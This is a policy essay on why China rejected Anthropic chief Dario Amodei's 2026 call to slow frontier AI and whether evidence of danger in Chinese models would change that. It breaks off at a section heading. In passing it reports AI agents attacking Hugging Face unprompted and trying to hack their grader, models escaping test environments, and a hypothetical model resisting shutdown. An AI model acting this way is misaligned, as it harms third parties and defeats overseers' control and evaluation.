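# China's refusal to slow AI development, and whether evidence of catastrophic risk in Chinese models would change it

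## The proposal to slow frontier AI and who speaks for China

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. American companies, led by OpenAI and Anthropic, build the strongest ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu trail them by about six to seven months. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and on the United States to seek an agreement with China about it. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against fearmongering and confrontation. The danger Amodei described had appeared in American models. Whether Beijing would respond differently if it appeared in Chinese ones depends partly on what he proposed and partly on who speaks for China.

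### What slowing down would mean

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow so that safety work can keep up. He says explicitly that training and technical progress would continue. A pause is stronger because it would halt the training of models beyond a given level, either for a set time or until some condition holds. Neither would take away the AI that people already use. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, everyone could still use ChatGPT exactly as before.

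Anthropic has set demanding conditions for a pause, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Such checking between states is called verification.

Pacing would be less restrictive than a pause, but it is harder to define. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. The lack of a measure is a bigger problem for agreements between governments than for those between companies, since two states that cannot agree on how fast capabilities are growing will struggle to agree on a limit. Some steps that sound like pacing also do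 not slow development. As ChinaTalk notes, if a company holds back a finished model for extra safety tests, the public gets it later but capabilities grow just as fast.

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and adds "We are not there yet." Amodei uses the term more loosely, for a process he says is starting across the industry and has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. He fears it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control what they build.

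Amodei's other reason is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would be a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. The forecast is his own judgement, and he offers no measurements to support it.

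When others proposed slowing down in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He is therefore an example of someone in charge of frontier development who changed position after seeing evidence, some of it from his own company's models.

### The three steps and the four levels

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would give outside experts access similar to its employees' so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this on its own, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), reported that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate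 of progress, which might require the US government to waive antitrust law. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones held back.

The Argentine news site Infobae pointed out that Anthropic can do little of this by itself. Letting outsiders watch does not slow development, and an actual slowdown depends on competitors, the US government and rival states. The criticism is fair when applied to the September essay.

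The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, by the policy professor Aditya Sinha, describes four rising levels of coordination with China that Amodei set out. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, which would not require anyone to build weaker models. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei likens it to SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles, and considers it barely possible, according to Infobae. The highest is a full pause, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him calling agreement on one "unlikely".

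Sinha makes a good objection to the SALT comparison. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks just like one where an AI is answering routine questions. The objection is much weaker against the bottom level, where the two governments would ban a use of AI that both have reason to fear. A government could easily reject a pause and accept a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, so China's refusal to slow down does not show that it would refuse a narrower ban.

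Amodei also wants the American lead over China to grow. He argues that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar) because it gives them room to slow down. He therefore backs export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants better protection against model theft and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

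Sinha sees an unresolved tension between slowing down and pulling further ahead. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the two conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American releases and would have less to learn from if those releases came later. That may reassure Washington, but it doesn't make the plan attractive to Beijing, which would be accepting limits while behind as the other side worked to keep it there. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objects to the language as well. He thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". He cites research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though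 he concedes that the research was about the public, not leaders.

### The essays of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to American law. Amodei repeated that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He restated the China step as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He therefore neither expects nor wants the top level of his own ladder at present.

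He proposed that US legislation require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with a 14-day wait, which exempts work on safety and security. If AI speeds up AI research, this wait slows the growth of capabilities, unlike a delayed release, because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps to make its successor.

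Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. The company was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research runs continued.

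Tech Trenches, a sceptical personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also told prospective shareholders, in its listing documents of 26 October, about a delay of more than a month, well before it made headlines. The blogger still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but it is short and nobody can audit it, and a Chinese official would have even less reason than an American blogger to accept it without proof.

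A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published a statement. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. These limits would cap capability, whereas Amodei's waiting period would slow its growth. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had already backed the September essay.

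Some people who worry about AI more than Amodei does think all this falls well short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that Amodei has to believe careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough, because nothing else would justify the company's being in the race.

### Washington also said no

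President Trump rejected the idea within days. He called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said in Ireland that "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to Sinha. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports him calling the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" and saying that the United States must not lose the race to China. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter." Sinha adds that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had phoned Trump and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry.

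The administration has accepted some measures. In September it agreed with China to set up a line of communication for AI incidents (the incident channel), which Amodei applauded in his November essay. He also cites a White House accord with AI companies that recommends steps similar to using embedded evaluators. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI.

The request that China turned down in September came from the head of an American company, and the American president had turned it down too. No one able to commit the United States had offered to slow down in return. The refusal shows how Beijing responds to a private proposal with export controls attached, but it is much weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a reciprocal offer from Washington.

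### Who speaks for China

In China, the Communist Party outranks the government, and statements on AI come from many levels of both. People who study Chinese policy first ask who is speaking and in what capacity.

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the Politburo, the group of senior leaders he heads, have the most authority. After an important speech or a Politburo meeting, the state news agency Xinhua usually publishes an official summary, and ministries and provinces repeat its phrases in their own documents. Analysts compare these summaries because a new phrase, or the disappearance of an old one, can be an early sign that policy is changing. But the summaries are abstract. For example, an instruction to attend to both development and security is compatible with either strict rules for AI developers or almost none.

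The premier comes next. He runs the State Council, China's cabinet, and uses his speeches and the government's annual work report to turn the leadership's line into tasks for officials. Analysts mostly see the premier under Xi as conveying that line rather than setting it.

The ministries also speak officially, but each only within its own field. The foreign ministry's spokespeople answer reporters' questions nearly every working day in language the ministry has approved, and their statements are good evidence of the position China wants to present abroad. Other bodies write the rules for AI developers, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A binding regulation from one of these is better evidence of how China will treat its own models than the foreign ministry's statements are.

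Qiushi is the Party's journal of theory, and an article's authority depends on who wrote it. Issues often open with a text by Xi, sometimes from a speech he gave months or years earlier. Such a text has Xi's full authority, and the decision to print it then is also informative. An article by a minister or a professor in the same issue carries much less authority and shows only what the Party is willing to see in print.

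Much the same is true of the state newspapers. An editorial in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, is close to an official statement, while a signed opinion piece there is not. The Global Times belongs to the same group but is a tabloid that often publishes combative commentary, and most analysts discount it. In its response to Amodei, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, it accused him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". That is useful as evidence of tone, but not of a decision by the leadership.

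Advisers' statements are harder to interpret. Some professors and heads of institutes brief officials or help draft rules, and foreigners hear from them often because they attend conferences and unofficial dialogues. An adviser may be testing an idea with permission, repeating a settled position or giving a personal opinion, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. Advisers tend to be franker than officials, but they cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf.

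Chinese companies come last because their statements are weak evidence of state policy, and like American companies they have products to sell. But they know their own models better than any ministry does, so their test results and release decisions are important evidence about risk.

The most specific remarks therefore tend to come from people who could not change the policy, while those who could change it speak in general terms. An adviser's alarm about a Chinese model would be a reason to look for a new regulation or a new phrase from the Politburo, but would not by itself be a change of policy.

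### What would count as a change

Domestic safety evidence here means test results or incidents that show catastrophically dangerous capability or behaviour in models built in China. Catastrophic dangers are mass casualties, very large economic damage and loss of control. The definition excludes false content and job losses, although Chinese regulators may act on those too.

Beijing could respond by tightening its domestic rules, for example by requiring companies to test for catastrophic risk before they train or release a model, or by forbidding the release of some models. That would be a real change even without foreign involvement and even if officials kept saying that development comes first. It would amount to pacing only if the rules slowed the growth of capabilities, which testing before release would not necessarily do.

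The Chinese government could also respond to evidence of danger by classifying the results, telling researchers not to publish or moving the work into closed laboratories. From abroad, this might look as if nothing had happened. Observers could not tell from the silence whether the government was taking the danger very seriously or protecting its industry's reputation.

The remaining possibility is coordination through mutual commitments between states, which could be as modest as sharing incident reports or as ambitious as limiting development. Only this response would answer Amodei's request to China, and it needs a willing government in Washington too. Beijing could also combine responses, for example by imposing strict new rules while classifying the tests that prompted them. Other countries would then see the rules without learning what Chinese testers had found.

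## What Chinese authorities have said about slowing AI

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay, the Chinese government replied directly to the call for a slowdown. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the three-sentence reply at the ministry's regular press conference, in answer to a Reuters reporter. That day's news stories about China's response relied on this reply, whose wording differs between official versions.

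### Guo Jiakun's answer of 14 September

In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), Guo calls AI a consequential technology for the wellbeing of all humanity and urges all parties to promote its open and inclusive development together. He warns that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" can only hinder global AI governance and benefit nobody.

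The most quoted word in the English version, "fear-mongering", differs from the Chinese. Guo's words were 散播各种威胁叙事, "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". "Fear-mongering" implies that the fear is exaggerated, so an English reader who knows the question was about AI will probably hear a dismissal of worries about AI. A threat narrative presents somebody or something as a threat, and Chinese readers are familiar with one in which the threat is China. For decades Chinese officials have complained about the "China threat theory", their name for foreign claims that China's rise endangers other countries. "All kinds of threat narratives" can include warnings about dangerous AI, but it is at least as natural to read the phrase as a complaint about people who call China a threat.

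Which threat he meant depends partly on what the reporter had asked, and state media reported the question differently. According to the transcript, the Reuters reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called on companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would put US national security at risk. The first Chinese-language report from the state news agency Xinhua, by Cao and Wu (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, mentioned only the call for a slowdown and named only Altman and Musk. An hour later, Xinhua's English-language *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) added Amodei but still left out what he had said about China. Late that evening, Wu and Cao (2026) published a fuller version under the same headline as their first report. It included both points from the question, as did the Global Times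 report.

| Version | Who called for a slowdown | The claim about China | What Guo warned against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Wu (Chinese, 15:37) | Altman, Musk | Left out | Threat narratives |
| Xinhua (English, 16:43) | Amodei, Altman, Musk | Left out | Fear-mongering |
| Wu and Cao (Chinese, 21:57) | Amodei, Altman, Musk | A continued Chinese lead would be a risk to US security | Threat narratives |
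| Global Times (English) | Amodei, Musk and others | China's AI development is a threat to US security | Threat narratives |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry (English transcript) | Amodei, Altman, Musk | A Chinese advantage would be a risk to US security | Fear-mongering |

A reader of only the first Chinese report would conclude that Guo had called the talk of slowing down a threat narrative. In the evening report, the same words directly follow the claim that a Chinese lead endangers America, and read as a reply to it. The Global Times also broadened that claim. Amodei had written about a Chinese lead, but the newspaper changed this to China's AI development in general, which makes him seem to object to China having advanced AI at all.

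The two Chinese reports also differ on a smaller point. Cao and Wu report that Guo warned against 恶意竞争, "malicious competition", which implies bad intent. Wu and Cao report the phrase as 恶性竞争, "vicious" or ruinous competition, which damages everyone involved. The evening version is probably the accurate one, because it puts Guo's words in quotation marks and agrees with the official English. People who want a slowdown give similar warnings about ruinous competition in AI.

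### What exactly he rejected

Guo might have been rejecting slowing down itself, the reasons given for it or the person who proposed it.

Guo said nothing about slowing development, limiting training or the conditions under which China might accept either. His call for "open and inclusive development" does not by itself rule out pacing as Amodei defines it, since development would continue under pacing too. But the reporter had asked about a slowdown and Guo could easily have welcomed some part of the idea, so it is fair to read his silence as a lack of interest.

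Amodei's reasons included the claims that frontier AI may soon become catastrophically dangerous and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Dismissing the first claim would have put Guo at odds with Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang, who had both warned about control over AI that summer, and with the minister of state security, who had published an article on AI risks the day before. Spokespeople who work from approved language rarely contradict senior officials. Guo's phrases "threat narratives" and "confrontation" also fit the second claim much better.

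The main problem with this reading is the English version. Both the ministry and Xinhua chose "fear-mongering" for foreign readers in a week when American newspapers were full of fears about AI. Professional translators would have known how the word would sound then, and they may have been happy with that.

Guo also named no person, company or country. He was blunter in January 2025, when the Biden administration tightened its export controls on AI chips and model parameters. Guo then accused the United States of misusing such controls to "maliciously suppress China" and of trying to preserve its hegemony, according to Xinhua's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*. He could have said the same of Amodei, who wants those controls kept, but may have held back this time because Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later.

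Much of the answer was also standard. In January 2025 Guo had already promised an "open, inclusive, universally beneficial" environment for AI. On 5 June 2026 his colleague Mao Ning, asked about rivalry between China and the United States, said that AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation" (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). Mao gave nearly the same reply even though nobody had asked her about slowing down. The September answer is therefore weak evidence that anyone in Beijing had studied Amodei's proposal and decided against it over the weekend. It looks more like the ministry's usual reply to questions about AI and rivalry.

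Guo was most likely objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat and declining to discuss a slowdown. He did not say that China would refuse to slow down. No such statement appears in the ministry's summary of Xi's July keynote on AI, the published remarks of its AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, or the AFP news agency's report of Li's June speech. The bluntest statement came from an adviser, Gao Wen, who told a Hong Kong forum in December that development is the main thing, according to the Russian report *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, published by sia.ru.

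Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, wrote that Beijing's response "indicates" that China and its AI industry will probably keep to their own approach. That is an inference, but I think few people who follow Chinese policy would doubt it. Guo gave better evidence for it than his answer when he said at the same press conference that Xi had just proposed an open-source AI initiative to the BRICS group of emerging economies and offered to lead in building an open-source community for it. A government planning to slow its AI developers would be unlikely to promise developing countries more of their work that same weekend.

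### The charge of containment

The Global Times published a much angrier text on Sunday, the day before Guo spoke. Beijing Daily carries the full Chinese version as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Aimed at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". American reports call it an editorial and Taiwan's UDN, in *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*, calls it a commentary, but neither label makes it the government's opinion. Beijing Daily credits it to the Global Times' account without naming a writer.

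The writer cited Amodei's support for export controls, a crackdown on distillation and better protection against model theft. Together, the writer argued, these measures amounted to a plan to strangle China, widen the gap, and only then offer to negotiate a joint slowdown. The writer concluded that Amodei's real purpose was to contain Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance.

This is a fairly accurate account of the order in which Amodei wants things done, though it adds a hostile motive. More surprisingly, the writer concedes that the rapid progress of AI has brought safety risks and a danger of technology running out of control, and describes these as problems for all humanity. The commentary objects to discussing global safety while containing China. Because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, the writer argues, cutting it off would increase the danger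 of losing control and make "pacing" pointless. Amodei would agree with part of this. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Even the harshest Chinese response to his essay therefore objected to the terms of a slowdown, and left open whether one on other terms would make sense.

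On 10 September, the Global Times reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig (2026) translated the report into English in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The newspaper became hostile once the warning was coupled with export controls.

Before any of this, Hu (2026) had accused the United States of keeping its best models from everyone else in the name of "safety", in *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a signed column in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily on 8 July. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models and for a time barred all foreign organisations and citizens from using them. At the end of that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. Hu saw these steps as "America First" applied to AI, but still ended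 the column by urging the two countries to cooperate on governing AI and managing its risks.

The English-language state newspaper China Daily has made a similar complaint. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) objects to American politicians who blame Beijing, without evidence, for local opposition to data centres in the United States, and its headline accuses Washington of distilling Chinese models while blaming China. The newspaper published the article on 7 August, five weeks before Amodei's essay, so the grievance did not begin as a response to him.

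Foreign reports of 14 September tended to blur the distinction between the foreign ministry's remarks and the Global Times commentary. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times opens with the ministry hitting back at a call to curb China's AI capabilities, although Guo had not mentioned curbs. Further down, the story separates his words from those of the Global Times. Mint opens by reporting that China criticised calls to slow development and impose tighter curbs on Chinese developers, then moves from Guo to the commentary and back to "Beijing's response". A hurried reader would conclude that the Chinese government had accused Amodei of trying to contain China, but that accusation came from a newspaper, and the ministry's response was much milder.

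Chinese officials do hold similar views. In the same week, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". It was responding to a different matter, an advisory in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation. The remark shows that officials are willing to accuse the United States of containment, but it doesn't show that Guo was making the same accusation.

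Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, put the underlying complaint more usefully than the Global Times did. If Washington wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" None of the Chinese statements contains an answer, and Amodei does not give a detailed one in his essay.

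### Official warnings of danger

Chinese leaders had themselves been warning about AI for months. On 24 June, Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", according to an AFP report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. He said "there could be serious consequences" if governance failed to keep up.

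Li's phrase is broader than loss of control in the strict sense. He was talking about technology in general, with AI as the leading case, and did not describe a system that its operators could no longer shut down. Still, he and Amodei were both worried that the technology is moving faster than anyone can make it safe. Amodei wants to slow the technology, while Li wants governments to regulate faster. Li's warning is consistent with having no interest in slowing AI, and that is probably his position.

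Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026) lists his four points: open and innovation-driven development; awareness of risk, with AI kept "secure and controllable"; learning between civilisations; and better global governance. His tone was welcoming, and *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported his call for a "symphony of global cooperation". Since Xi outranks everyone else quoted here, his second point is the most authoritative Chinese statement on the dangers of AI, but it is very general. "Secure and controllable" is an old phrase in Chinese technology policy, where it has often meant technology that foreign suppliers cannot interfere with.

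A later speech by Sun Xiaobo makes what Xi said clearer. Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, told a United Nations gathering in Xi'an on 21 August that Xi wanted governments to take seriously both the inherent and the secondary risks of AI and to ensure that it is "always under human control". This is hard to read as a remark about foreign suppliers. The inherent risks presumably come from the technology itself and the secondary ones from its use. If so, Xi has made loss of control part of the official line, though only in one clause and without saying how likely he thinks it is.

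"Some AI models are said to have the capability to attack critical infrastructure", Sun also told the meeting, and countries must face such risks squarely. He didn't name the models or vouch for the claim himself. He proposed joint work to prevent abuse and malicious use, both of which involve people misusing AI. He offered nothing specific for a system that attacks infrastructure on its own initiative, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before.

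Sun also repeated the standard comparison of development and security to the two wings of a bird, and went further, saying, "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development." An official could quote that sentence to justify holding back a dangerous Chinese model, or justify pressing ahead by quoting Sun's statement in the same speech that China is committed to a "smart economy and smart society" by 2035. The published position supports either course, which is presumably one reason so many ministries can repeat it.

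Sun's speech also helps explain Guo's warning that fear-mongering would hamper "global AI governance", because Sun described what his ministry means by the term. He wants the UN to be the main channel, developing countries to have a larger voice and get help building their own AI, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China set up, to have a role. His description does not include limits on the capability of frontier models. He also objected to letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI, and a plan that starts with a handful of American companies agreeing among themselves how fast everyone may develop it is close to that.

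The warning closest in time to Guo's answer came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. In an article published on 13 September, the day before Guo complained of fear-mongering, Chen called for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Both are Chinese officials, so Chen's article is good evidence that Guo's complaint was not aimed at concern about AI in general.

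It is weaker evidence that Beijing shares Amodei's particular concerns. In the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that the leadership is less afraid of rogue AI than of people using the technology to tear society apart. Her reading fits a minister whose job is to protect the political order. The word he used, 安全, does not help to settle the matter, because it means both "safety" and "security". A system for managing "AI security risks" might test models for dangerous capabilities, or it might equally look for rumours and foreign spies.

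In the same week, the defence minister, Dong Jun, told a forum in Beijing that countries should do more to assess the risks of emerging technologies, share experience and write rules together, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). Sharing experience of risks would be a modest form of coordination, and he proposed it within days of an answer that many foreign readers took as a refusal.

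### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

In mid-November, a few days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, an article in the Party's theory journal Qiushi went further than any of these speakers. It warned that during an intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in capability that recursive self-improvement might set off, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This account comes from *Trump on superintelligence* by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), who also collected reactions to the article.

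Part of the dispute is over Qiushi's term 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which uses the ordinary word for a bomb going off. A burst could mean little more than very fast progress, which Chinese leaders often praise. But the choice of word matters less because Qiushi also mentions diverging goals and human survival in its warning, and those ideas belong to the stricter meaning.

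Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who specialises in Chinese AI policy, calls the wording in Qiushi the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese scientists have said similar things at conferences, but their remarks there bind nobody. The outlet matters because officials across the country read Qiushi to learn what the Party considers correct. After November, any of them could raise the possibility of human extinction without seeming to repeat an American view.

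However, jacquesthibs notes that some may read the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. An article signed by Xi would have removed that doubt. More seriously for anyone hoping that China will accept pacing, the article describes the most extreme danger in the whole debate but doesn't call for slowing down, the remedy Amodei drew from that danger. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the process that would lead to it. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

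Given its timing, the article may also have had a diplomatic purpose. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. An article on the shared danger would have prepared Party members for such an agreement. An editor may also have chosen the subject simply because it was topical.

On balance, the article changed what a Chinese official may call dangerous, but there is no sign so far that it changed what the government intends to do. It would be such a sign, and would support Sheehan's emphasis, if the phrase "intelligence explosion" appeared in the summary of a Politburo meeting, in the premier's work report next spring or in a regulation with penalties. Gao Wen's remarks in December point the other way, but they carry only an adviser's authority.

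### What the statements leave open

When Xi, Sun and the foreign ministry all talk about keeping AI under control, an outsider can be confident that this is the agreed position and that a local official who ignored it would be taking a risk. Public statements can also show the position changing. Li spoke of "losing control of technology" in June, and Qiushi used the much stronger phrase "human survival" in November.

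These statements are poor evidence of what the leaders say to one another. Nobody outside knows whether the Politburo has discussed Amodei's proposal, what it was told about the attack on Hugging Face, or whether anyone there argued for a limit. On 14 September, Xinhua left the claim about China out of its first report and restored it six hours later. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone gave an instruction or the reporters just had more time.

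Guo did not say how safe any model is, and the leaders did not vouch for Chinese models in their statements either. If testers found that a Chinese model could help an amateur make a bioweapon, or that it resisted being shut down, Guo could repeat his three sentences without contradicting the finding. Officials could tighten the rules at home or open talks with Washington without having to retract an earlier assurance, or they could keep the finding secret and leave their public statements unchanged.

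## Why Beijing refuses: four explanations and what each predicts

In September, the foreign ministry only hinted at why China has no interest in slowing down, when it complained of fear-mongering and confrontation. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ministry also dismissed the proposals as designed to preserve American technological supremacy. That accusation does not appear in the ministry's own transcript and is closer to what the Global Times wrote. Outsiders therefore have to infer most of the reasons from what officials, advisers and companies say and do. Beijing may distrust the people asking, or it may be unwilling to accept a limit while it is in second place. Chinese leaders may also think runaway AI is too far off to act on, or they may not want to risk the growth and foreign influence that AI brings.

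These explanations predict different responses to the discovery that a Chinese model is dangerous. If Chinese leaders refuse to slow down because they think the danger is remote, finding it in a Chinese model should change their minds. If they refuse because China is behind, they would still have that reason after the discovery, since it would not narrow the gap.

### Distrust of the people asking

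Four months before Amodei asked the industry to slow down, his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), which asks Washington to tighten export controls and disrupt Chinese distillation, and suggests that this could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but says the talks have the best prospects "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". A Chinese official who read *2028* in May and the pacing essay in September could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted China to negotiate from weakness.

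Anthropic had said similar things before. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap. He added that Anthropic refused to serve any majority Chinese-owned company, wherever it operated.

It is also unclear when Washington would consider its lead large enough. Several people there told Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks American policy implies that the answer is "the larger, the better". If so, Beijing could not expect any safety concession to end the controls.

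*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and calls AI a "core sovereignty capability". Some analysts think US chip controls already force China to slow down, which would mean Americans are asking Beijing to agree to a restriction that the United States already imposes on it.

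Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem.

The dispute over distillation has made the distrust worse. In February, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models that it attributed to Chinese distillation, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. ChinaTalk describes an Alibaba campaign, reported in September, of 151 million exchanges that focused on software engineering and long tasks. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Schaefer reports a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation is itself an unfair trading practice and proves the United States wants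 technological hegemony.

In the months after Americans proposed slowing down together, they also slowed China down without its agreement. American companies made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning from users. Over the autumn, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting computing power in other Asian countries. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases as a result.

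Despite this distrust, Chinese officials believe American evidence about American models. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that the head of China's main security agency warned of AI-led attacks on critical infrastructure and pointed to the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited incidents in which American models had broken out of their test environments. Both officials seem to have treated the danger as real. Their government is suspicious of the proposed remedy and of the people who would gain from it.

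An American test of a Chinese model would be a harder case. Anthropic's May paper cites a US government test of a DeepSeek model as part of its argument for staying ahead, so Chinese officials would have some reason to see the next such test as serving the same goal. If distrust is the main obstacle, a finding by a Chinese laboratory or regulator should count for far more in Beijing than the same finding by an American one. A Chinese finding could lead to strict rules at home, but coordination with Washington would be less likely because Beijing would still distrust it. Officials might keep the finding secret, fearing that Washington would use it to justify more controls.

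The source of a finding should matter less for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run them. If an American laboratory reported that such a model was dangerous, Chinese testers could download it and repeat the test instead of having to trust the Americans. Their government would still have to let them publish the results.

### The gap, and the fear of staying second

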